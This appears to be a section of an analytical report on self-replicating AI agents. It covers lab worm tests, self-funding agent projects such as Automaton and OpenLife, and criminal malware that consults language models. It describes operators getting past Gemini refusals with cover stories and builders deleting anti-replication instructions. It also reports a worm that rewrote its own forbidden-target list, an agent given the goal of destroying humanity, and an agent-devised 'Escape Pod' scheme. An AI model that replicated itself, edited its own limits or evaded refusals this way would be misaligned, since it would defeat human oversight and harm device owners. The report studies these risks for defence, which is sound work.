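Saxton tried the other extreme, a very small model, on the computer that controls the lights in his house. That computer also has four gigabytes of memory, enough for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial proves little, but a model that makes this kind of mistake would have trouble infecting a stranger's television.

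Anthropic's other tests measured skill more than speed. The nine-billion-parameter model succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which is the best evidence that a worm could handle a variety of devices.

Copies can also learn from their predecessors. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If set-up were the only obstacle, that would multiply *R* by almost 1.9, raising an *R* of 0.6 to about 1.1 and giving the line of copies a chance of lasting.

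Agents spread from machine to machine in only one of Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.2 reached eight imitation Android devices. The table compares that test with the others.

| Test | How the agent got in | Where the model doing the reasoning ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, main runs | Mostly by finding and using weaknesses | The laboratory's shared processors | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines, on average |
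| Toronto, separate test | Researchers supplied the logins | The laboratory's processors at first, then the target | Model and copy running in 22 of 32 attempts |
| Anthropic, TV boxes | Researchers installed the model | The 15 boxes together | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Anthropic, imitation devices | Through an open connection with no login | A separate server | All eight devices in four of five trials |

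No system in the table did everything that a worm living on household devices would have to do. The Toronto worm broke into its targets with help on the reasoning, and the TV boxes infected nothing, although they did their own reasoning. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the gap in a statement that Saxton quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Outside experts on the Anthropic study

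Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, gave the most detailed criticism. In Nolan's account, he pointed out that the researchers had launched the agents with their own testing software, explicitly instructed them to spread, and deliberately left the targets open. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo, a writer for the technology news site The Register. It also cites Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

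News reports expressed some of the same reservations. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the simplified tests left out some security steps. Another report, *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), called the finding "necessarily tempered" because the experiments also revealed serious obstacles.

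Kurtzer's objections are strong if the worry is that AI will start spreading by itself, because a test in which somebody launches an agent and orders it to spread can't show what the agent would do unprompted. The objections are much weaker if the worry is people who deliberately build self-replicating agents. Their software would also launch the agents and order them to spread, so the Anthropic and Toronto tests were realistic in that respect.

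The open connection is a problem on either view, because the test measured how well GLM-5.2 could copy files and set up software on a machine anyone could enter, not whether it could break into a locked one. Nolan notes that some cheap devices are insecure, but the test does not show how many a worm could find and enter. The Toronto worm had to break into most of its targets, so this criticism applies much less to it, although nobody was defending those targets either.

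### Small models and the end-of-year forecast

Zhou and Freeman forecast, in what they called a rough estimate, that small models would match GLM-5.2 at replication. At the beginning of December 2026, the forecast period had a few weeks left. Other tests suggest that whether small models can match GLM-5.2 depends heavily on the harness and the targets.

Zhou and Freeman define a small model as one with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.6-27B fits that definition, and it had already replicated across four machines by May. The Toronto worm also used a fairly small model, and people had written tools for the part it did badly. A builder willing to do the same does not have to wait for a small model that can complete the whole cycle on its own.

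The forecast is about the models' skill, not the speed of the gadgets they would run on. Even if it comes true on time, a 26-billion-parameter model as good at replication as GLM-5.2 could take three days to write those 100,000 tokens on 15 television boxes.

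## Public projects that want agents to fund and copy themselves

Some builders put agents on the open internet and invite people to watch. The Toronto worm, by contrast, never left its laboratory, and Anthropic's agents spread only among imitation devices. Most of the public agents try to earn money instead of breaking into computers, and some builders want their agents to spend that money on copying themselves.

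### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, somebody used Auto-GPT, a free harness that lets a language model prompt itself, to build an agent and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, so the company could have blocked it.

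Nothing stopped the agent from starting, and Futurism reports that it almost immediately began looking for nuclear weapons and for supporters on Twitter. It achieved little beyond attracting an audience. Know Your Meme reports that its first video drew more than 119,000 views, but that its attempts to recruit other AI tools failed.

Immortality is the goal closest to replication, but the agent reportedly worked on weapons research and tweets. GPT-3.5 was far too weak to achieve any of the three goals, so the case is weak evidence about how dangerous such agents are. But it does show that somebody was willing to give an agent an openly harmful aim as a public stunt, and that a commercial model acted on it.

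### Automaton's wallet and its three laws

Sigil Wen, who posts as Sigil, announced Automaton on 18 February 2026 under the name Conway Research. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports his claim that no earlier AI had funded, improved and copied itself "without a human".

According to the project's own guide, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet on first launch and asks the person for a name and a first prompt. The agent then repeatedly reads its balance and history, chooses an action and observes the result. It can run commands, register web addresses and send payments. It pays for its server and model from the wallet in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency.

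With the wallet, an agent does not have to pass the bank-style identity check that every model failed in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests. Conway Cloud, the hosting service Wen set up for the agents, accepts stablecoins and does not require a human to open an account.

As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, then does as little as possible while it looks for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. Switching models could also change how readily the agent refuses requests, since the cheaper model may behave differently.

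An agent that does well can reproduce. It rents a new server, puts money in a new wallet, writes the child's first prompt and leaves it to run. The child inherits three laws, in order of priority. The first forbids harm, including fraud, malicious code and breaking into other systems, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". The third forbids deception and gives the creator full rights to audit the agent, but states that the agent owes strangers nothing. None of the three limits how many children an agent may have.

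The guide calls these laws immutable because the software does not let an agent edit the file that holds them. This is less reassuring given that the Toronto worm rewrote its own list of forbidden targets. The restriction also applies only to the agent. The project's licence lets anyone change the code, so a builder can delete the first law before launch.

The models on offer at launch included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, saw a contradiction, because an agent that depends on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is hardly sovereign. Such an agent also remains subject to those companies' refusals, filters and bans, which it could avoid by using Kimi.

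### Did any automaton earn a living?

Nancy reports that the project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its launch. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands were running and constantly checking for software updates. He was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

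Those are signs of demand, if they are accurate, but an agent spending its creator's starting money creates the same demand as one spending its earnings. Registration also costs little, so one enthusiast can register many agents. Wen was vague about which agents made money and how, explaining that profitable ones keep their methods quiet, as human traders do. That may be true, but he could give the same explanation if none were profitable.

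*Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article credited to an agent called Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and reports a remaining balance of about $7.61. The balance shows that the agent still had credit, but it doesn't show that the agent had earned any. A person could also have written the article in the agent's name.

Enthusiasts launched a cryptocurrency token called CONWAY before anyone had shown that the project's agents could fund themselves. The token's total market value briefly passed $11 million, then fell sharply. According to Nancy, its promoters said part of the trading fees would go to Wen.

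The evidence that agents reproduce is even weaker. The code has functions for launching child agents and tracking their lineage, so an automaton with money could presumably use them. But Wen's public claims were about how many agents were running, and he did not say how many agents other agents had started and paid for. That number, along with the source of the child agents' money, would have been much more informative than 18,000 registrations.

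By late May 2026 interest had fallen. The entry *automaton* in SourcePulse, a directory of open-source software, shows 4,524 stars (a form of bookmark) on the project's page, 214 of them from the previous 30 days. Nobody had changed the code for a month, and the directory rated the maintainers as inactive. It is unclear how many automatons, if any, were still running at the end of 2026. Existing agents can run without active maintainers, but those that rent servers and models from Conway Cloud would stop if Wen stopped paying for the service.

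### Six agents with $600 each

A more carefully documented experiment became famous in a garbled form. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats the popular version, based on a single thread on X. In that version, a Japanese team gave six AI agents $600 each and left them unattended. Five ran out of money and shut down, while one, Sami, supported itself and was still running five months later.

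The experiment is OpenLife, and its builders describe it quite differently. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLife* that none of the six agents earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running on an allowance of $15 a day, and in mid-June they still described all six as active.

The team still opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added software that the agents asked for, but it let the agents choose what to do each day. The first agent, sami, writes in *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026) that its instructions were simply "Live freely."

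Sami, which started on 27 March, and a second agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two others used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model running on a local machine, so it was the only agent whose model a provider could not switch off.

Sami nearly ran out of money in its first week. The harness woke it every five minutes, and each time it looked for tasks, found none and went back to sleep. The agent reports in *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) that it spent 85% of its budget this way. The researchers then lengthened the interval.

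Finding work was harder. *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that by early June the agent had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, all from one early project. That income would have covered about a day and a half of its costs. The publishing site dev.to had banned the agent, GitHub had suspended its account, and a marketplace had rejected all its bids.

These figures come from the agent's own blog, so they need some caution. The original $600 and four weeks of allowance add up to only about $1,000, so either the team gave sami much more money than its paper mentions or the agent's total is wrong. Around the middle of June, a stranger paid $5 for a collection of sami's essays, equal to eight hours of its allowance. The paper describes this sale as the first income any agent earned on its own, outside assigned tasks, so the earlier $50 may have come from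 an assigned project.

The popular story is correct that Sami was still writing in August. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) mentions that data collection for a further paper had ended on 14 July. *What It's Like to Be Told Good News* (samiopenlife, 2026) says that paper drew on a survey of six agents, which is hard to reconcile with five of them having died in poverty.

The OpenLife paper reports no replication. The closest thing to it was an "Escape Pod" scheme that the agents devised among themselves to preserve an agent if its host machine failed. An encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere only after the others agreed that the machine had failed, so the scheme would not increase the number of agents.

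### The price of a child

An agent that pays for its own offspring must earn more than it spends and save enough to start a child. If it earns *e* dollars a day, spends *c*, lasts *T* days and gives each child a starting balance of *s*, the number of children it can afford is at most

(*e* − *c*)*T* / *s*.

A line of agents funded only by its own earnings will die out unless each agent pays for more than one copy on average. In an example from *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an agent with $50 builds a web page for a client. The client pays $40, running the model costs $30, and the agent keeps $10. Five such jobs would earn enough to start a copy with the same $50. If each job took a day and work never ran short, the number of agents could double every five days.

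The position paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), from the National University of Singapore and Berkeley, illustrates the same cycle with an agent that spends 75 cents for every $5 it earns. Sami's accounts show about $47 spent for every dollar earned, so it had no surplus to pay for a copy of itself.

Some members of the Japanese group had earlier built much simpler programs that did reproduce. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, describe small programs that sell digital pictures and copy themselves once they have collected enough money. Each copy differs slightly from its parent, and programs with popular pictures make more copies. In 2022 the group counted 225 of them on a test network, where the currency has no real value. The programs contained no language model, so model refusals could not have stopped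 them.

A builder can also pay for the copies. A hundred agents on OpenLife's allowance would cost $1,500 a day, which a rich enthusiast could afford for a while. But the budget limits the population's size, and the population ends when the builder loses interest or the card stops working. One determined person can create a lasting population only if the agents can get money without that person. They could steal it, for example, and the Toronto worm did something similar by using its victims' processors.

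### Ordinary requests

A model can refuse to help an agent replicate only if it recognises the request, and in these projects the requests might give little sign of their purpose. An agent has to do paid work, rent a server, install a free harness, copy a folder of text files and transfer money. Customers ask commercial models for help with all of these tasks every day, and none involves the unauthorised access that the Qwen models often cited when they refused.

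As with the Toronto worm, the harness handles much of the replication. Automaton has a built-in function for launching a child, so the model only has to decide to use it.

An automaton's model has some chance to object to the whole plan, because its instructions state that it must earn money to survive and its tools include one for making child agents. A developer could train a model to decline when these features occur together, especially when no human operator is in charge. But Wen describes his agents in these terms because he is proud of them. A builder who expected a refusal could describe the same agent as a small business opening a second branch.

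Training a model to refuse every request to start another agent would be a poor solution. Alice wanted nothing unusual when she asked BobClaw to copy itself to a server she was paying for, and companies routinely run many copies of the same agent. A dangerous replicator differs in that nobody will be supervising it or able to stop it later. A model usually cannot verify that from a single conversation. The provider is better placed to judge because it sees all the requests from an account.

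OpenLife shows that a builder can easily remove an instruction against replication when it is only text. OpenClaw, the harness the project is based on, included the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted that clause and the description of the agent as a personal assistant, and instead told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world.

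The agents then did much more on their own initiative. The researchers made other changes around the same time, so they can't say how much of the increase came from the new instructions. They report that none of the models refused, including three from companies that train their models to decline harmful requests. They also saw no agent try to seize resources or escape supervision, which may explain the lack of refusals.

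Sami describes declining an offer to replace its name with human names on a research paper, and believes it lost a place at a conference as a result. The model apparently did not object to being told to survive.

### Copying the instructions instead of the weights

These projects fit the danger described in *Personality Self-Replicators*, the LessWrong essay that introduced BobClaw. Most research had focused on models that steal and copy their own weights, which is hard for the best models because their developers guard them. The essay argues that agents like BobClaw will probably spread first because they need to copy only their text files.

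Its author thinks this combines the advantages of older replicators. A computer virus copies itself easily but cannot adapt to an obstacle its programmer did not foresee. A chain letter can spread widely, but only if people pass it on. An agent can solve problems as it meets them and does not need people to pass it on. It can also alter itself simply by adding a line to its own files. The versions that spread best will become the most common, even if no one intends it.

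The expected harms are scams, spam and wasted computing power, on the scale of computer viruses, which is modest by the standards of the subject. In the discussion under the essay, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. The author was optimistic mainly because only a few companies offered models that could run such an agent for long, so those companies could intervene.

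A reader who ran an OpenClaw agent was sceptical for more practical reasons. The agent needed an expensive model and asked permission before doing half the things he wanted. He thought that commercial models were intelligent enough for self-perpetuating mischief but not disposed to it. He expected this protection to last six to nine months, until open-weight models caught up.

His deadline has now arrived. GLM-5.2 has roughly caught up with Opus 4.6, the model he had in mind, on short hacking tasks but not on long ones. OpenLife also gives some reason to doubt that the agents' passivity came entirely from the weights. If deleting a few sentences from the harness made the agents more active, at least part of their caution came from text that a builder could delete.

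Another commenter doubted that agents could use the modern internet at all, because almost none of those he had used could pass even an old version of the CAPTCHA test. Masumori and colleagues also had trouble with CAPTCHAs and phone verification, which is partly why people opened accounts for their agents. These checks are much less of an obstacle when a builder is willing to help, and Conway Cloud was meant to remove them as an obstacle. The commenter also pointed out that early failures would give defenders time to learn, and sami's bans from one site after another support this.

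A third commenter estimated a 50% chance that replicators of this kind would appear by the end of 2026. He expected successful agents to make many poorly funded copies instead of a few well-funded ones, because copies are so cheap. If a thief emptied the wallet of one copy out of a hundred, the other ninety-nine would survive. He warned that a crackdown that killed most but not all of the agents would leave the most resistant ones, as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the most resistant bacteria.

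Refusals that stop most copies would be a partial measure of this kind, but not necessarily worse than nothing. If they keep *R* below 1, the population shrinks, and a smaller population has fewer chances to produce a version that the models accept. The warning applies mainly if refusals stop working before all the agents are gone.

The commenters also disagreed about whether some early replicators would be welcome. One thought clumsy agents would use up the easiest money before better ones arrived. Another hoped they would alarm the public in time, and suggested leaving the first defences weak. A reader replied that a disaster people had allowed on purpose would convince nobody. The essay's author agreed that a warning might be useful but thought the harm was more certain.

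A month after the essay appeared, researchers tried copying a character by fine-tuning a model's weights. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, they took an AI persona that had spread through online communities and fine-tuned GPT-4o to support it. They then had the persona direct the fine-tuning of an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, and later of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The new versions kept the persona's identity without the original prompt, and the persona had difficulty telling them from itself. A line of agents might therefore move from a commercial model to an open-weight one and keep its character, if somebody paid for the training.

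### Builders' reasons

Wen presents his project partly as a safety measure. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks it is better to build autonomous agents in the open, where a community can watch them develop, than to let them emerge in private. The Conway Research guide is more ideological in tone, with the complaint that people have built minds that can think for themselves but "have not let them act for themselves".

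The Japanese researchers want to study life. Their 2022 paper set the goal of making agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". In OpenLife, they describe their method as building a system that tries to persist and learning from its difficulties. They can still halt any agent. Unlike Wen, who published his full code, they are cautious about releasing theirs because others could misuse it.

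Some builders have a financial interest as well. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, a blog post in the voice of an AI, describes a trading agent whose human creator takes 20% of the profits as a "silent VC" (a venture capitalist who doesn't interfere). The agent keeps the rest and could use it to start other agents.

Buterin told Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." As quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", meaning that people would have fewer chances to see and correct what the agents do. He expected the result to be junk for now, but thought more powerful AI would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster. Wen also had defenders, including Nader Dabit, a software developer quoted by Nancy, who wanted more crazy experiments in cryptocurrency and thought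 that a bad idea should be left to die naturally. That is sensible advice about most software, but an agent that succeeds in copying itself might keep spreading even if it was a bad idea.

*Personality Self-Replicators* presents Wen as foolish rather than malicious. If so, his case closely fits the unilateralist's curse. Buterin, whose ideas the project superficially resembles, publicly told Wen that he had misjudged its value, but Wen went ahead. He did not need anyone else's agreement to make the code available to thousands of people.

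These cases show that some people deliberately build self-replicating agents, but not how many do. Builders who want attention announce their projects, and those whose projects have a token attached have reason to exaggerate. Builders whose agents failed have nothing to announce, and any whose agents make money have reason to keep them secret. Criminals are missing from the sample because they hide what they do.

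The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If six independent agents all fail to support themselves, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%, and OpenLife's agents were not independent, since they shared a harness and a team. Much lower rates would matter if enough people tried. If only one in a thousand of the 18,000 registered automatons had covered its own costs, 18 agents could have started trying to earn enough to fund a copy.

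## What investigators have seen criminals and states do

Unlike Wen, criminals and spies do not announce their AI agents, so outsiders learn about them mostly from people who investigate attacks. By October 2026, the investigators who had publicly addressed the question knew of no self-replicating agent that ran its own model outside a laboratory.

In May, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, said that malware has moved copies of itself around for decades, but that nobody had done so "in the wild, as far as I know" with a local model (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Limacher (2026), in *AI Worms*, an article for the security firm InfoGuard, also found no documented case by the end of July. In October, Zhou and Freeman still described small replicators as something that might soon be possible.

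Limacher added that an autonomous AI attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, showed attackers already had some of the abilities a worm needs. Several other investigations support his claim.

### Agents that broke in but did not copy themselves

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. According to AI Magazine (2026), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, to carry out complex hacking tasks, not just to give advice. The certification company AI CERTs says Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but notes that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Even if the figure is right, people could still have chosen every target.

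Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and does not describe any agent that copied itself. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to profit from it.

Some of these agents still had abilities that would make a replicator dangerous. A Russian-speaking espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected, and the group used the new version against its targets. A worm with that ability would be hard to stop, but in this case people still decided where the malware went.

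Other groups ran many agents at once. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had a lead agent divide its work among many helpers, while another 13 agents collected documents on a schedule without supervision. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These groups started more agents on their own systems and so got the scale that replication might offer.

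The case most like a worm involved a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a group (Anthropic does not make clear which), who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against every target with small changes. After stealing a victim's access keys for commercial models, the operation automatically switched to those keys, so the victim paid for the next attacks. But the agents never installed themselves on victims' machines, so shutting down the attacker's own machines would have stopped them all.

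In May 2026 the security firm Sysdig found an agent moving through a victim's systems by itself. AI CERTs reports that after the initial break-in, the agent made four moves between machines, reached an internal database in under an hour and copied out its records within two minutes. It was much faster than the Toronto worm, though it was stealing data and did not have to install a copy of itself on each machine.

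Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it investigated, so more AI autonomy did not always mean more damage.

### Malware that consults a model

While running on a victim's machine, some malware sends requests to a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first examples the group had found, and the 2026 tracker adds PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones.

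| Program | Model | What the model did | Did the program copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, hosted by Hugging Face | Wrote commands to collect documents and system details | Google reports no copying |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, hosted by Google | Rewrote the program to evade antivirus software | It tried to |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Searched for passwords and other secrets | Google reports no copying |
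| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, hosted by Google | Worked out where to tap and swipe on the phone's screen | Google reports no copying |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials, and ran whatever commands came back. Because it didn't carry its own copy of the model, Hugging Face could have blocked its access.

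PROMPTFLUX is the only one of the four that tried to replicate, by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders, as worms did long before language models. One version also prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite its code. Each new version was meant to include the same instructions, so the rewriting could continue indefinitely. Had it worked, it would have been close to a self-replicating agent that relies on a model hosted by someone else. But its author had switched off some unfinished parts, and Google found that it could not yet compromise a device or network. Every copy also depended on a Gemini access key written into the code. Google disabled the associated accounts and services, then trained Gemini to refuse such requests.

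The makers of PROMPTSPY built it so that they can send infected phones a new Gemini key at any time, so blocking one key does not disable the malware permanently. They still have to obtain new keys, which Google can keep looking for.

Attackers can also spread malicious code through software packages. A package is code that other programmers build into their own software, so one altered package can reach thousands of machines. QUIETVAULT steals the credentials that developers use to publish code and packages. A program that used those credentials to insert itself into the victim's packages would be a worm, but Google reports only that QUIETVAULT steals them. In 2026 a group called TeamPCP attacked AI software and the packages it depends on. Google says the attackers themselves tried to move from there into wider networks, in some cases to deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until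 the victim pays.

### What operators did when a model refused

The clearest account of a refusal in a hacking operation comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group. An operator linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer he had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it helped after he presented the request as part of a legitimate exercise. He then used the same excuse in many later requests to avoid further refusals.

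An Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals, and got around them with a cover story and a few extra prompts. But while asking Gemini for help with a program, it revealed the address of its control server and the program's encryption key. Google used that information to disrupt the group's campaign and may have ended it, so using a model that its opponents could observe hurt the group more than the refusals did.

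A refusal had a more lasting effect in one of Anthropic's propaganda cases. An operator working for Russian interests in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to draw the security forces' attention to them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims attributed to anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but on Anthropic's account Claude never produced the accusation most likely to get somebody hurt.

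A builder would probably find it easier to get around a refusal, as the hackers did, than to accept a partial result. Propagandists can still use an accusation without a name, but an agent that completes only some of the steps needed to copy itself does not replicate, so its builder would have strong reason to try again.

Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the hacking operations. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points to Mythos's safeguards, which greatly reduce the help it gives hackers. That may well be the reason, but criminals may also have had less access to those models or used them undetected.

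Many people got some help from AI before they lost their accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. HODL FM reports that people used 560 of them to get help developing malware.

### Cheaper ways to get free computing

Replicators appeal to criminals most obviously because their victims pay for the computing. The security firm ReversingLabs emphasises this when discussing the Toronto worm, because attackers have usually been limited by what they could afford to run.

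Criminals can already get much the same benefit by stealing access keys. A stolen key gives them a better model than most captured machines could run, without having to transfer the model's weights. Anthropic points out that the key is also worth money and makes an attack look like the work of the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys to run an entire month-long campaign, gaining internal access to at least 14 political and media organisations.

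Moving the weights is slow, and it also risks detection. O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. A smaller model would be harder to detect but would make more errors.

The owner of a stolen API key, or the provider, can cancel it. If providers cancelled stolen keys very quickly, more criminals might run their own models instead. For now, stealing another key is probably easier.

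The other attraction is persistence, since a population of copies can survive the loss of any one machine. Attackers have simpler ways to achieve that too. The hacktivist planted malicious code in one victim's backups, so restoring them would bring the infection back. PROMPTSPY covers the phone's "uninstall" button with an invisible layer, so pressing it does nothing.

Underground markets give some idea of what criminals want from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that sellers advertised almost every notable tool on sale there in 2025 as helping with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. The quality of these products varies. Expel's *AI malware* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as saying that using WormGPT, which is just an open model told to be malicious, is like painting a house with a toothbrush. He thinks that criminals lack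 the money and researchers to build a good specialised attack model, but that states probably have one. The Toronto worm did not need a specialised model, though, so a criminal's worm might not need one either.

Consistent with this evidence, Jeff Watkins, a consultant interviewed by Live Science, expects criminals to use agents to speed up familiar attacks before anyone releases an uncontrolled model onto the internet.

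### The trouble with a successful worm

Earlier worms show what can go wrong for the owner. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examine 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2017. Conficker, which a Ukrainian criminal group released in 2008, infected about ten million machines. The group wanted a botnet, a network of hijacked computers it could control to make money. But Conficker spread so far and drew so much attention from security experts that the group never dared use it for a major attack.

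WannaCry, which apparently came from North Korea, was meant to raise money through ransoms. It infected about 230,000 systems, but its payment addresses received only about $250,000, roughly a dollar per system, partly because of mistakes in the code. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it did about $1 billion of damage. By comparison, North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted attack and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another.

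Ransomware gangs usually prefer to choose their victims, for similar reasons. Negotiating with a few rich companies takes less work than negotiating with thousands of small ones, and the gang can avoid victims that would attract police attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Another gang, BlackMatter, said it avoided certain industries.

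A worm may not stay within such limits. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine in 2017, but it caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide and hit companies in Russia too. An AI worm could in principle follow instructions about whom to spare, though the Toronto worm did not always do so. The owner could keep a way to command the copies or shut them down, as botnet owners do, but defenders could then find and seize it. Giving up that control makes the worm harder to stop but much less useful to someone who wants to be paid.

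States have further reasons to hold back. A software flaw good enough for a major worm is also valuable for espionage, which governments largely tolerate from one another. Using the flaw in a worm would reveal it. A destructive worm might also damage the attacker's allies.

### Who might accept the trade

These disadvantages would not matter to a hobbyist who wants to cause chaos or show off, because he isn't trying to collect a ransom or run a quiet botnet. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of machines. They stopped mainly because better email filters and faster security updates made worms harder to spread. Terrorists might also ignore the threat of arrest, though Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has released a major data-destroying worm.

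North Korea is the government most likely to release a worm for money, because sanctions limit its other income and it has few internet-connected systems of its own for the worm to damage. A state at war might release one to cause disruption, as Russia did with NotPetya. Russia has apparently not used a worm since, perhaps because NotPetya affected other countries.

Halstead and Righetti estimated the probability that, over a year, at least one attacker of each kind would be willing to launch a worm that destroys or locks data, if they were able to. They also asked four security experts and 13 people with strong forecasting records for their estimates.

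| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts (median) | Forecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The four experts agreed about individuals but hardly at all about organised groups. With so few experts, one changed answer could shift a median substantially. The survey was also about destructive worms in general, and a replicator that only spreads might appeal to more people.

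The top row makes it possible to estimate *w*, the chance that one able person tries in a given year, which until now has been a number chosen for illustration. The survey suggested that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. If all of them were able to launch a worm, a 99% chance of at least one attempt would mean that

1 − (1 − *w*)^1,000,000 = 0.99,

which makes *w* about 1 in 220,000. The experts' 90% makes it about 1 in 430,000. Both are far below the 1 in 1,000 used earlier. At 1 in 220,000, if only 10,000 hobbyists were able to launch a worm, the chance of an attempt in a year would be about 4.5%. With 100,000 able it would be 37%.

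These numbers are rough, because a guess of 99% could easily have been 99.9%, which would raise *w* by half. But they suggest that very few of the people able to do this would try, which strengthens the case for refusals that keep the number of able people small. The typical respondent to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected closed models with safeguards to carry less risk than open-weight models without them. Several respondents noted that the safeguards would mainly affect less skilled attackers.

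### Attacks that AI companies cannot see

An AI company can observe little beyond what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation itself once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on other companies, journalists and public records. It also chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

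A provider cannot see what another provider's customers do, and no provider can see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run themselves. In 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planning a mass attack had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Its investigators were highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They did not think the model was Gemini. Google might never have known that the criminals had used a model if they had tidied the code.

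A worm that ran its own model would be invisible to the model's developer, but its victims might still notice it. Security firms examine infected machines, where a model file of many gigabytes and a busy graphics processor would be hard to hide. Their lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no large, fast AI worm was spreading by October 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow one on television boxes and other household devices, which hardly anyone inspects.

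These reports also cannot show how many attacks refusals have prevented. Investigators write about people who kept going after a refusal, because those people went on to do something worth investigating. Someone who asked for help with a worm, got a refusal and lost interest would leave almost no evidence, and the company whose model refused could not tell them apart from someone who then downloaded an open-weight model.

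## What else stands in a builder's way

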